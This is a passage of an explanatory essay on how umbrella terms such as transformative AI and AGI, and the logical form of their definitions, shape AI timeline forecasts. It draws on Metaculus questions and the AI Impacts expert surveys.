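# Whether umbrella terms such as transformative AI distort forecasts

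## What the umbrella terms mean and what they cover

"Transformative AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are names for artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or outdo people at most kinds of work, or change society on a very large scale. Researchers, companies and governments use these terms to argue for policies and to make forecasts, which usually give the probability that such AI will exist by a given year. Each is an umbrella term that covers several developments, or components, which could arrive at different times or not at all. The components include faster economic growth, job loss, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and automated research. Some critics argue that giving one date for all the components misleads people who plan around it. Others reply that AI capabilities tend to advance together, in which case using a single term does little harm.

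Suppose that an economist and a defence analyst both put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 30 per cent. The economist means that the world economy will be growing several times faster than it does now. The analyst means that swarms of autonomous drones or AI-run cyber operations will leave today's leading armed forces outclassed. If warfare has changed in this way by 2040 but economic growth is ordinary, only the analyst's event will have happened. A minister who thought the two forecasts agreed would be mistaken, and could not tell whether the 30 per cent was a reason to rewrite unemployment insurance or to buy air defences.

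Researchers have written about both the economic and the military readings. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) sets out a research agenda that begins with growth, innovation and income distribution but also includes geopolitics and safety. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) describes a growing perception that AI would transform international security, with little clarity about how. The military reading also covers more than one kind of effect. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

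### Why Karnofsky defined the term by its effect

The term "transformative AI" comes from grant-making. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and had to explain which AI it meant. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) started with how a funder compares causes, which is by how many people a development would affect and how deeply. The most significant changes he could think of in history were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He briefly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than either of them.

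Karnofsky wanted to put aside debates with no bearing on AI's impact, such as whether a machine could have humanlike consciousness or emotions. He also didn't want to presuppose a system with the full range of human abilities, since strength in a few domains might be enough to make AI transformative. His examples were AI that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments; AI that speeds up particular, highly important sciences but is limited elsewhere; and AI that makes surveillance far more powerful by reducing the labour needed to interpret data. A term such as AGI would exclude these systems, although their risks and benefits might deserve as much attention. The breadth of his term also mattered to his forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, because he thought there were many possible paths to it, some of which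 did not require engineers to replicate most functions of the human brain.

Because the short definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer one. AI is transformative if it meets one or more of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
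- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

He called this list "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The conditions also can't all be checked at the same time. Evaluators could check the condition about jobs as soon as a capable system exists, even if no firm has bought it yet. The conditions about research and weapons depend on what people later credit with a great transition, which may take decades to settle.

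The broad term was a reasonable choice for Open Philanthropy, a funder that had to decide whether any very large effect was likely enough to justify spending money. Which effect came first made little difference to that decision. But the term's breadth can harm decisions such as a government's choice of what to prepare for, and by when.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, often taking it to mean something smaller. He attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that typically refers to a much milder change. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world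 wars. His account of the misunderstanding is one organisation's impression and not a survey, but it suggests that people reading a forecast of transformative AI may expect a smaller change than the forecaster meant. A footnote adds that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the impact to have happened by its forecast date, only a decent chance that it would be more or less "locked in" by then, which seems hard to check at the time.

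### Rival definitions and neighbouring terms

Other writers gave the term different meanings. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) considered Karnofsky's definition and three others, and judged all four somewhat ambiguous.

In a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe wrote of advanced systems whose long-term impacts may be "as profound as the industrial revolution". Like Karnofsky, they compare AI's effects to a historical event without specifying what to measure. Forecasters would get different answers depending on whether they measured output, health or military power. The industrial revolution also took about a century in Britain, so "by 2040" could mean that the transition has begun by then or that it is complete.

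Dafoe's own 2018 research agenda has no such yardstick. It defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what would count as radical. The word "or" matters as much, because a shift of power from one state to another would meet the definition even if nobody became richer.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, defines transformative AI differently from the other sources. He places AI on a continuum from narrow systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to a superintelligent general AI. Transformative AI is somewhere in the middle, able to do more than a narrow task but short of superintelligence. This definition depends only on capability, so a system can meet it without changing society. A present-day model that writes software,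 translates and answers legal questions arguably qualifies already. A superintelligence would very likely count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition but is too capable to count under Horowitz's.

People have since added several definitions to these four. The most measurable is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years; at 30 per cent it doubles in under three. This definition would suit the economist in the example above, but it excludes the analyst's military upheaval unless an economic boom accompanies it.

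That wording appears in Matthijs Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which gives an idea of how crowded the vocabulary has become: 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. Maas sorts them by what they describe, which may be the form of a system, the technical path towards it, its effect on society, or some critical capability it has. Transformative AI belongs with the terms for societal effects. Its best-known neighbours mostly do not:

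- AGI is, on most definitions, AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all tasks. Maas lists about twenty wordings of this kind, and a few more that turn on economic competitiveness, such as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) urged researchers to say explicitly what they mean by the term and to measure a system's performance, generality and autonomy.
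- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term in surveys of AI researchers for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys ask about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over every occupation, and the two questions have drawn answers decades apart.
- Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

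Karnofsky expected that anything fitting one of these descriptions would probably also meet his condition about jobs, so his term is the broadest of the group. A forecaster who swaps one term for another can switch, without noticing, from predicting what a machine is like to predicting what it can do or how it will affect society.

Maas does not object to broad terms in themselves. He points out that people also disagree about the boundaries of "the environment" and "energy", yet nobody concludes that environmental or energy policy is meaningless. This is a good defence of AGI as the name of a subject, but a weaker defence of AGI as a dated event, because the environment and energy are not events whose arrival people forecast.

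### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to keep the term "transformative AI" but improve it. Like Karnofsky, they preferred it to "AGI" because they thought a broad range of systems deserves concern, but they called its inclusiveness "a limitation as well as a strength". They drew on the history of technology to distinguish three properties of a change.

The core property, which every transformative change must have, is practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo the change even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would disrupt health care and trade and very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed the calculations of great powers. The other two properties come in degrees. Breadth is how many areas of life a change affects, and extremity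 is how large the change is relative to its period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone derive three levels from these properties.

| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical analogue | Their examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance; drone swarms |
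| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making; software that people operate in ordinary language |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, with radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or automate much of science |

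The middle level corresponds to what economists call a general-purpose technology, which most sectors use and which prompts further inventions. It starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses and spillover effects. Steam engines, semiconductors and computers are other examples. For the top level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that a single technology had ever caused change on that scale, and thought clusters of technologies were a more likely cause. They thought AI might still do it because it is an underlying method that yields its own cluster of technologies, from language processing to robotics.

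Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for a lower level of change than Karnofsky does. His benchmark, the industrial revolution, corresponds to their top level, "radically transformative AI", and their "transformative AI" is the level below it. They considered transformative AI in their own sense plausible within a decade, and remarked that many people think radically transformative AI is hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible. The two statements are consistent because they concern different levels, but a reader who applies Karnofsky's definition to their timeline will take them to be predicting change on the scale of the industrial revolution by the early 2030s.

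Another weakness is that the definitions refer to AI with the "potential" for a given effect, because nobody can be certain of the effect in advance. This wording is sensible for a taxonomy but awkward for a forecast, since people may still dispute a system's potential long after its release. The scheme also has no separate level for changes that are narrow but extreme, though a change in warfare can be as extreme as any. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that, for pragmatic reasons, they chose examples in which breadth and extremity rise together. They also accept that surveillance or autonomous weapons might affect society beyond their own domain, through entrenched authoritarian rule or a war between great powers.

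Still, the levels don't support the common assumption that smaller transformations come first and give warning of larger ones. Steam power began with limited uses and led to the industrial revolution, while nuclear weapons did not directly lead to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether radically transformative AI could arrive without the lower levels coming first. If it could, the absence of an economic boom or a military upset would be weak evidence about how close it was.

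### Why nuclear weapons and electricity need different forecasts

Both technologies changed the world irreversibly, and someone in 1900 might have grouped them under a heading such as "transformative physics". A single forecast for that heading would have been almost useless, because the two changes worked through different mechanisms.

Nuclear weapons needed only a few adopters to change how great powers planned. Once one state had a working bomb and others believed it might use it, they had to plan differently, whether or not any other state ever owned one. Forecasters of such a technology have to judge whether the device is feasible, which governments will pay for it, and how their rivals will respond. The decisive event happens on a particular date, and productivity statistics would be the wrong place to look for it.

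Electricity had its large effects through mass adoption. A laboratory demonstration changed little until factories and households had bought equipment and other inventors had built things that ran on current. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary innovations, so disappointing productivity figures can precede a very large effect. Forecasting this kind of transformation requires estimates of prices, rates of adoption and the pace of complementary invention. The forecast is a curve over decades, with no obvious date on which the transformation arrives.

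Economic effects do not always follow the pattern of electricity, or military effects that of the bomb. Horowitz argues that AI is much closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to a weapon, since armed forces can build it into vehicles, intelligence analysis and command systems. Among the terms that Maas collects is "general-purpose military transformation", a gradual process in which such a technology raises military effectiveness through many innovations and through industry at large. Defence analysts therefore also have to choose between a sudden upset and a slow accumulation, a choice the umbrella term hides. Dafoe (2022), for instance, writes that AI could transform welfare, wealth and power more than "the nuclear revolution or industrial revolution". The magnitude is clear enough, but the two revolutions unfolded so differently that the comparison gives a forecaster no specific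 event to date.

### The components

Karnofsky's three conditions roughly divide the subject into jobs, AI-centred technologies such as weapons, and research. Adding cyber attacks to the weapons gives three groups of components that differ in who has to act before anything happens and where the evidence would appear.

The economic components of these terms are growth, productivity, wages and employment. They depend on decisions by millions of firms and households, and national statistical agencies usually report them after a delay.

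Military and cyber components include autonomous weapons, surveillance, attacks on computer networks and effects on nuclear deterrence. Fewer actors are involved, much of the evidence is secret, and the general capability of AI models may be a poor guide here. Horowitz sets transformative AI aside in his article and studies narrow applications because he judged them the most likely to affect armed forces over the following two decades.

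Automated research means AI that takes over the work of scientists and engineers, including those who build AI. It can begin inside a few laboratories, without wide adoption or a government decision. It is also the component most likely to speed up the others, since faster research could lead to new weapons and products sooner. Karnofsky later named this component "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, and forecast it instead of transformative AI.

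## How a compound definition sets the forecast date

Karnofsky's longer definition counts AI as transformative if it meets any one of three conditions. If it required all three, a forecaster with the same beliefs about jobs, research and weapons would have to give a later date, and the difference can be more than a decade.

### "All of", "any of" and "most of"

Under an "all of" definition, the event happens when the last component occurs. Full automation of labour (FAOL) has this form, so a single occupation that can't yet be automated is enough to delay it. The same is true of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but for tasks instead of occupations.

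An "any of" definition is met as soon as one of its conditions is met. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined this way with respect to technical paths. TAI is not an easy target, because its effect must be enormous, but if one path fails, the others remain open.

A "most of" definition is met once enough of its components have arrived, so a few very late ones don't affect the date. OpenAI's charter describes AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, adopts a similar definition. The date also depends on how the work is counted. If each kind of work counts in proportion to its wages, well-paid desk work weighs heavily, and software might meet the definition with little help from robots. If hours of work count instead, farming, cooking and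 building weigh more, and the date is probably later.

When a definition requires several conditions to all be met, adding another can delay the forecast date but never bring it forward. A researcher who adds a test to a definition of AGI to make it more rigorous may therefore also make the forecast later. The reverse holds when any one of several paths is enough to meet the definition. A funder who thinks of another route to transformative AI raises its probability, even if that route is unlikely, and the forecast date either moves earlier or stays the same.

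The forms also differ in how precisely people can tell which components have arrived once the definition is met. If the definition requires all five components, they know that every one has arrived. "At least three of five" can be met by 16 different combinations, and "at least one" by 31.

Logical form does not explain every gap between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Both are "all of" definitions, the first covering tasks and the second occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to take over every occupation, and the 69-year gap must have another source. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that differing definitions account for only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions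 from the same data.

### Five components with even odds

Suppose a forecaster gives each of an umbrella term's five components a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030: much faster economic growth, large job losses, automated research, damaging AI-run cyber attacks, and widespread use of autonomous weapons. What probability should she give to the umbrella term itself?

If the components are independent, they behave like five tosses of a coin. The chance that all five arrive is (1/2)⁵, which is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent. The chance that none arrives is also 1/32, so the chance that at least one arrives is 31/32, or 96.9 per cent. Three or more arrive in 16 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, so the chance of "at least three of five" is 50 per cent.

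Independence is a strong assumption, because the components share causes, such as investment in computing power. A standard way to model shared causes is to give each component a hidden score, or latent variable, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The component arrives by 2030 if its score is positive, which keeps its own odds at 50 per cent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, each can be treated as the sum of two independent draws with the same spread, one shared by all five components and one specific to that component.

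Each score is the sum of an individual draw and the common draw, so all five scores are positive when the common draw with its sign reversed is smaller than every individual draw. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, reversing the sign gives another draw from the same curve. That makes six independent draws, each equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that all five components arrive is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. By the same reasoning, the probability that none arrives is 1/6, which leaves 83.3 per cent for at least one. Every count from zero to five is equally likely, so the probability of three or more arrivals is 3/6.

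With perfect correlation, the components either all arrive by 2030 or all fail to, and the three definitions give the same answer.

| Correlation between components | All five by 2030 | At least three by 2030 | At least one by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.1% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 1 (perfect) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The forecaster's belief about each component is the same in every row of the table. Only the correlation between components changes, and as it rises, the gap between "any" and "all" falls from about 94 percentage points in the top row to zero in the bottom row. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves a gap of 67 points, so the choice of definition matters unless capabilities advance together very closely. Anyone who multiplies the component probabilities to get the chance of "all five" has assumed, perhaps without meaning to, that the components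 are independent, as in the top row.

The probability of meeting "at least three of five" is 50 per cent whether the components are independent or perfectly correlated, but only because each component has exactly even odds. If each had a 30 per cent chance, the probability would be about 16 per cent for independent components and 30 per cent for perfectly correlated ones.

### From probabilities to dates

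Most headlines about AI forecasts give a date rather than a probability. The date is usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The same reasoning applies to these dates. Suppose the waiting time for each component is exponential, meaning that a component that has not yet arrived always has about a 13 per cent chance of arriving in the next year. The chance that it is still missing halves every five years, so its median is five years.

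With five independent components, the chance that all of them are still missing halves every year, five times as fast as the chance for a single component. The median for "any of" is therefore one year. For "all of", the chance that every component has arrived reaches one half when each has an 87.1 per cent chance of having arrived (the fifth root of one half) and a 12.9 per cent chance of still being missing. That takes just under three halvings of the chance for a single component, or about 14.7 years.

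Intermediate thresholds fall between these figures, with a median of 2.7 years for at least two components, 5 for at least three and 8.4 for at least four. The same set of beliefs therefore supports headlines of "one year away" and "fifteen years away", and a newspaper comparing them would wrongly report a deep disagreement.

Real components don't all have the same median, and a slow one affects an "all of" forecast much more than an "any of" forecast. If four components keep their median of five years and the fifth has a median of twenty, the median for "all of" becomes about 24.5 years. Even if the four quick components all arrived tomorrow, it would fall only to 20, because the slow one would still be missing. The median for "any of" is about 1.2 years and would barely change without the slow component. A forecast for an "all of" event can therefore change little despite rapid progress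 on most of its components.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Something like this may have happened on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Since 2020 it has carried two compound questions about general AI. The less demanding one is the work of Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. An earlier wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets out four criteria, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

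- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which a chatbot has to pass for human.
- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that turns on ambiguous pronouns.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
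- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The second question concerns the "first general AI system", and its criteria need only be within reach of some humans. They appear in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a stored copy of the page from March 2026:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges set out to unmask it.
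- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields.
- It reaches a high first-attempt score on a programming benchmark.

Both definitions require a single unified system to meet every criterion, so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify. For the weakly general question, "unified" means that the system could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

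By February 2026, only the game was left on the weakly general list, according to a social media post by the business professor Ethan Mollick that Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reposted. He credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd score and GPT-4 with the SAT. His post is not a ruling by Metaculus, and it names a different system for each criterion. Later models can presumably meet all three, but the SAT criterion also limits the training data, and outsiders can hardly check that for a model trained on much of the internet.

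On the general AI list, leading language models have very probably passed the exam-style questions, and the adversarial Turing test and the model car look like the main obstacles. Robotics has been moving fast. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the company's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, and people working with it needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one by itself in under ten minutes. But steering a walking robot is still some way from fitting the small parts of a model car.

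### How the medians moved

The medians on the two questions changed as follows over 2025 and 2026.

| Date of reading | Median, weakly general AI | Median, first general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
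| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) saved in February 2025 shows a median of April 2030, though that figure may be from before that month. Both medians therefore moved later during 2025 and earlier in the second half of 2026.

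The median forecast for the weakly general AI question was 2050 in early 2020. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that the median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 then passed with the question still open.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost 14 months later, while AI systems' scores on many benchmarks rose. The two readings are 11 months apart, and a constant yearly chance of arrival would account for 11 months of the change, because each month without an arrival moves the median one month later. The remaining change is small, with the median going from about 21 months ahead to about 24. This still leaves unexplained why a year of visible progress didn't bring the median closer.

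### Whether one unmet criterion explains the delay

One hypothesis is that forecasters expected the Atari game to be the last criterion met. If they regarded the other three as already met, better exam scores would not have changed their forecasts, and only evidence about games could have brought the date forward. Consistent with this, a participant in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

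General-purpose models were also bad at unfamiliar games until well into 2026. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent on a set of interactive games without instructions, all of which humans had solved. The scoring was harsh, since a system that took ten times as many moves as a person scored only 1 per cent for that level. But one model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 per cent on a game known in advance, using software written for that game, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. In April, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quoted the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues, who expected "almost certain failure" from a language model in a game it had not seen. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a famous game with published walkthroughs, so these results are only a rough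 guide to how well models would play it.

Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes to learn the game, while the compound question allows 100 hours. On 31 August 2025 the separate question's median was 28 February 2026, six months away, while the compound question's median for weakly general AI was almost 20 months away. If the game had been the only thing missing, the compound question's median should have been six months away or less, because its version of the task is easier. The comparison is loose, because the separate question had 61 forecasters, compared with 1,674 for the compound question, and may have accepted a specialised game-playing program. By early November the separate question's median had slipped to 29 April 2026, still about six months away.

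The movements of the general AI question are also hard to explain by a single game. The question has no Atari criterion, yet its median also moved later in 2025, if the stored copy is roughly right about where it started. It then fell by about 27 months between June and autumn 2026, while the weakly general median fell by nearly ten. Something relevant to both lists of criteria probably contributed. One candidate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which on 3 September scored 62.7 per cent on the same set of unfamiliar games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That result is direct evidence about game-playing, but people could also have read it as a sign of general ability and revised every component at once, which in the worked example corresponds to updating on the common draw.

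So the idea that one unmet criterion kept the forecast date late remains a hypothesis. It helps to explain why better exam scores did not shorten the wait, but it does not account for over a year of the August 2025 wait or address the general AI question. The requirement for a unified system may have mattered as much, and so may doubts about whether anyone would run the tests, since a company has little to gain from showing that its flagship model can explore 24 rooms of an old Atari game. To separate these explanations, Metaculus could ask about each criterion in the exact words of the compound question and compare the medians.

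### The case for a precise compound question

Such questions can at least be scored. The question about weakly general AI resolves when a system is directly shown to meet the criteria or its developer credibly states that it does. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the qualifying system first became public, even if the ruling comes later.

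If "AGI" is left undefined, nobody can say whether a forecast of "AGI by 2026" was right, as events in September 2026 showed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* questioned whether GPT-6 Astra had demonstrated general intelligence. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* treated Huang's post as marketing, but also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write one definition of AGI and then argued from a stricter list of ten requirements.

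A precise "all of" question is clearly better than an undefined term, but it can be easy to score and still miss what people care about. Bettors in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that the system which settles the general AI question will not deserve the name AGI. This is weak evidence, because only seven people had traded and the person who set up the bet judges the outcome. The worry is still reasonable, since a system might build the model car and pass the tests without being able to acquire new skills.

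A score for a compound question also gives little information about the forecaster's reasoning. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. A question with four criteria supplies one result, perhaps after many years, while four separate questions would supply four. A forecaster might correctly date the chatbot, pronoun and mathematics criteria but expect the game criterion to be met in 2025. On the compound question, she would get the same score as someone who expected all four to be met in 2025 and was wrong about every one.

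## How the wording of a question moves the answer

Metaculus spells out its tests in detail, but most surveys of experts define human-level AI in a sentence or two. AI Impacts, a research group, used short definitions like these in its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. These surveys are the strongest direct evidence on the effect of wording, because they asked different groups of researchers different questions about nearly the same event.

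### The AI Impacts surveys

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to people who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. The invitations offered $50 and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be especially likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found no response bias large enough to change the results much, but they could not rule it out with such a low response rate.

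They asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

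Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Very late answers strongly affect the result, which people often call the median forecast although it is not the middle respondent's answer. If 45 per cent of respondents saw no chance of the event this century, the other 55 per cent would have to be 91 per cent sure of it, on average, for the averaged curve to reach 50 per cent by the century's end.

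| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which was much smaller, with 352 respondents, and put FAOL 122 years ahead. The newest figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them about 21 months later, in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since their employers now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The 2042 date reflects what academic and industrial researchers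 thought at the end of 2024, and opinion may well have moved since.

Between 2022 and 2023, forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) moved much more than those for individual tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, in both years. On average, the 50 per cent date for a task moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the expected wait for HLMI also shrank more in proportion, by about a third compared with perhaps a tenth for a typical task. Respondents do not seem to have based their forecasts for HLMI and FAOL on their forecasts for individual tasks.

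The choice of question has less effect on the early end of the forecasts. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 at the 50 per cent mark, but it is still large for anyone planning for a one-in-ten risk, who would have had either four or fourteen years to prepare.

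### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. They gave a random half of respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability at each. In 2023 the respondents who gave years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

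Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two forms, and the definition was the same in both, so the 17-year difference must come from the form of the question. It is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In both earlier rounds, answers from people who named probabilities also implied later dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in the headline date of 2047.

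Wording can have far larger effects on very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Participants who first saw example odds of rare events gave much lower answers, and estimates from different versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Researchers with mathematical training may be less easily swayed, but they may not be immune.

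### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is harder to explain, since FAOL should logically come no later than HLMI. The gap doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers, because the two questions went to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

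In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues explain this by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's text contradicts them, because the FAOL definition includes the same feasibility instruction as the HLMI definition and concerns machines that someone could build, whether or not anyone buys them.

A second slip in the RAND review makes the gap look less strange than it is. Grace and colleagues compared every task with every occupation. But when Sarma and colleagues discuss the 69 years, they describe HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is wording from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A long gap between "most professions" and "all occupations" would be easy to understand.

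Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review under their direction, and that they checked and revised it. They list conflated concepts among the recurring errors they had to correct. These two mistakes may be left over from the models' draft, although human authors make such mistakes too. The mistakes do not undermine the review's general conclusions, but they are a good reason to take a survey's definitions from the survey itself.

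Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they list several candidates. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. Others may have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not. There is some evidence against the second explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). If doubts about robots' ability to do physical work had driven the late dates, one would expect more answers like electrician and fewer like mathematician.

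The questions also differed in what came before them. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so people who feared a war or a collapse could give FAOL a later date without being inconsistent. Only the FAOL question followed questions about particular occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and the occupation the respondent thought would be automated last. Because the preamble, the examples and the definition all changed together, we cannot tell from the survey how much each contributed to the difference in forecasts.

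One response is to treat the two questions as noisy measurements of a single event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers into one estimate, partly because the lack of a single headline figure had made the results difficult to summarise. Pooling is reasonable if the definitions are equivalent, but it hides the survey's most informative result, that experts' answers differ by decades depending on how the event is described. The FAOL answers are also not necessarily the distorted ones. Both dates depend on the hardest work to automate, and only the FAOL respondents had just thought about the last occupation to become automatable.

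### Asking for a share of tasks

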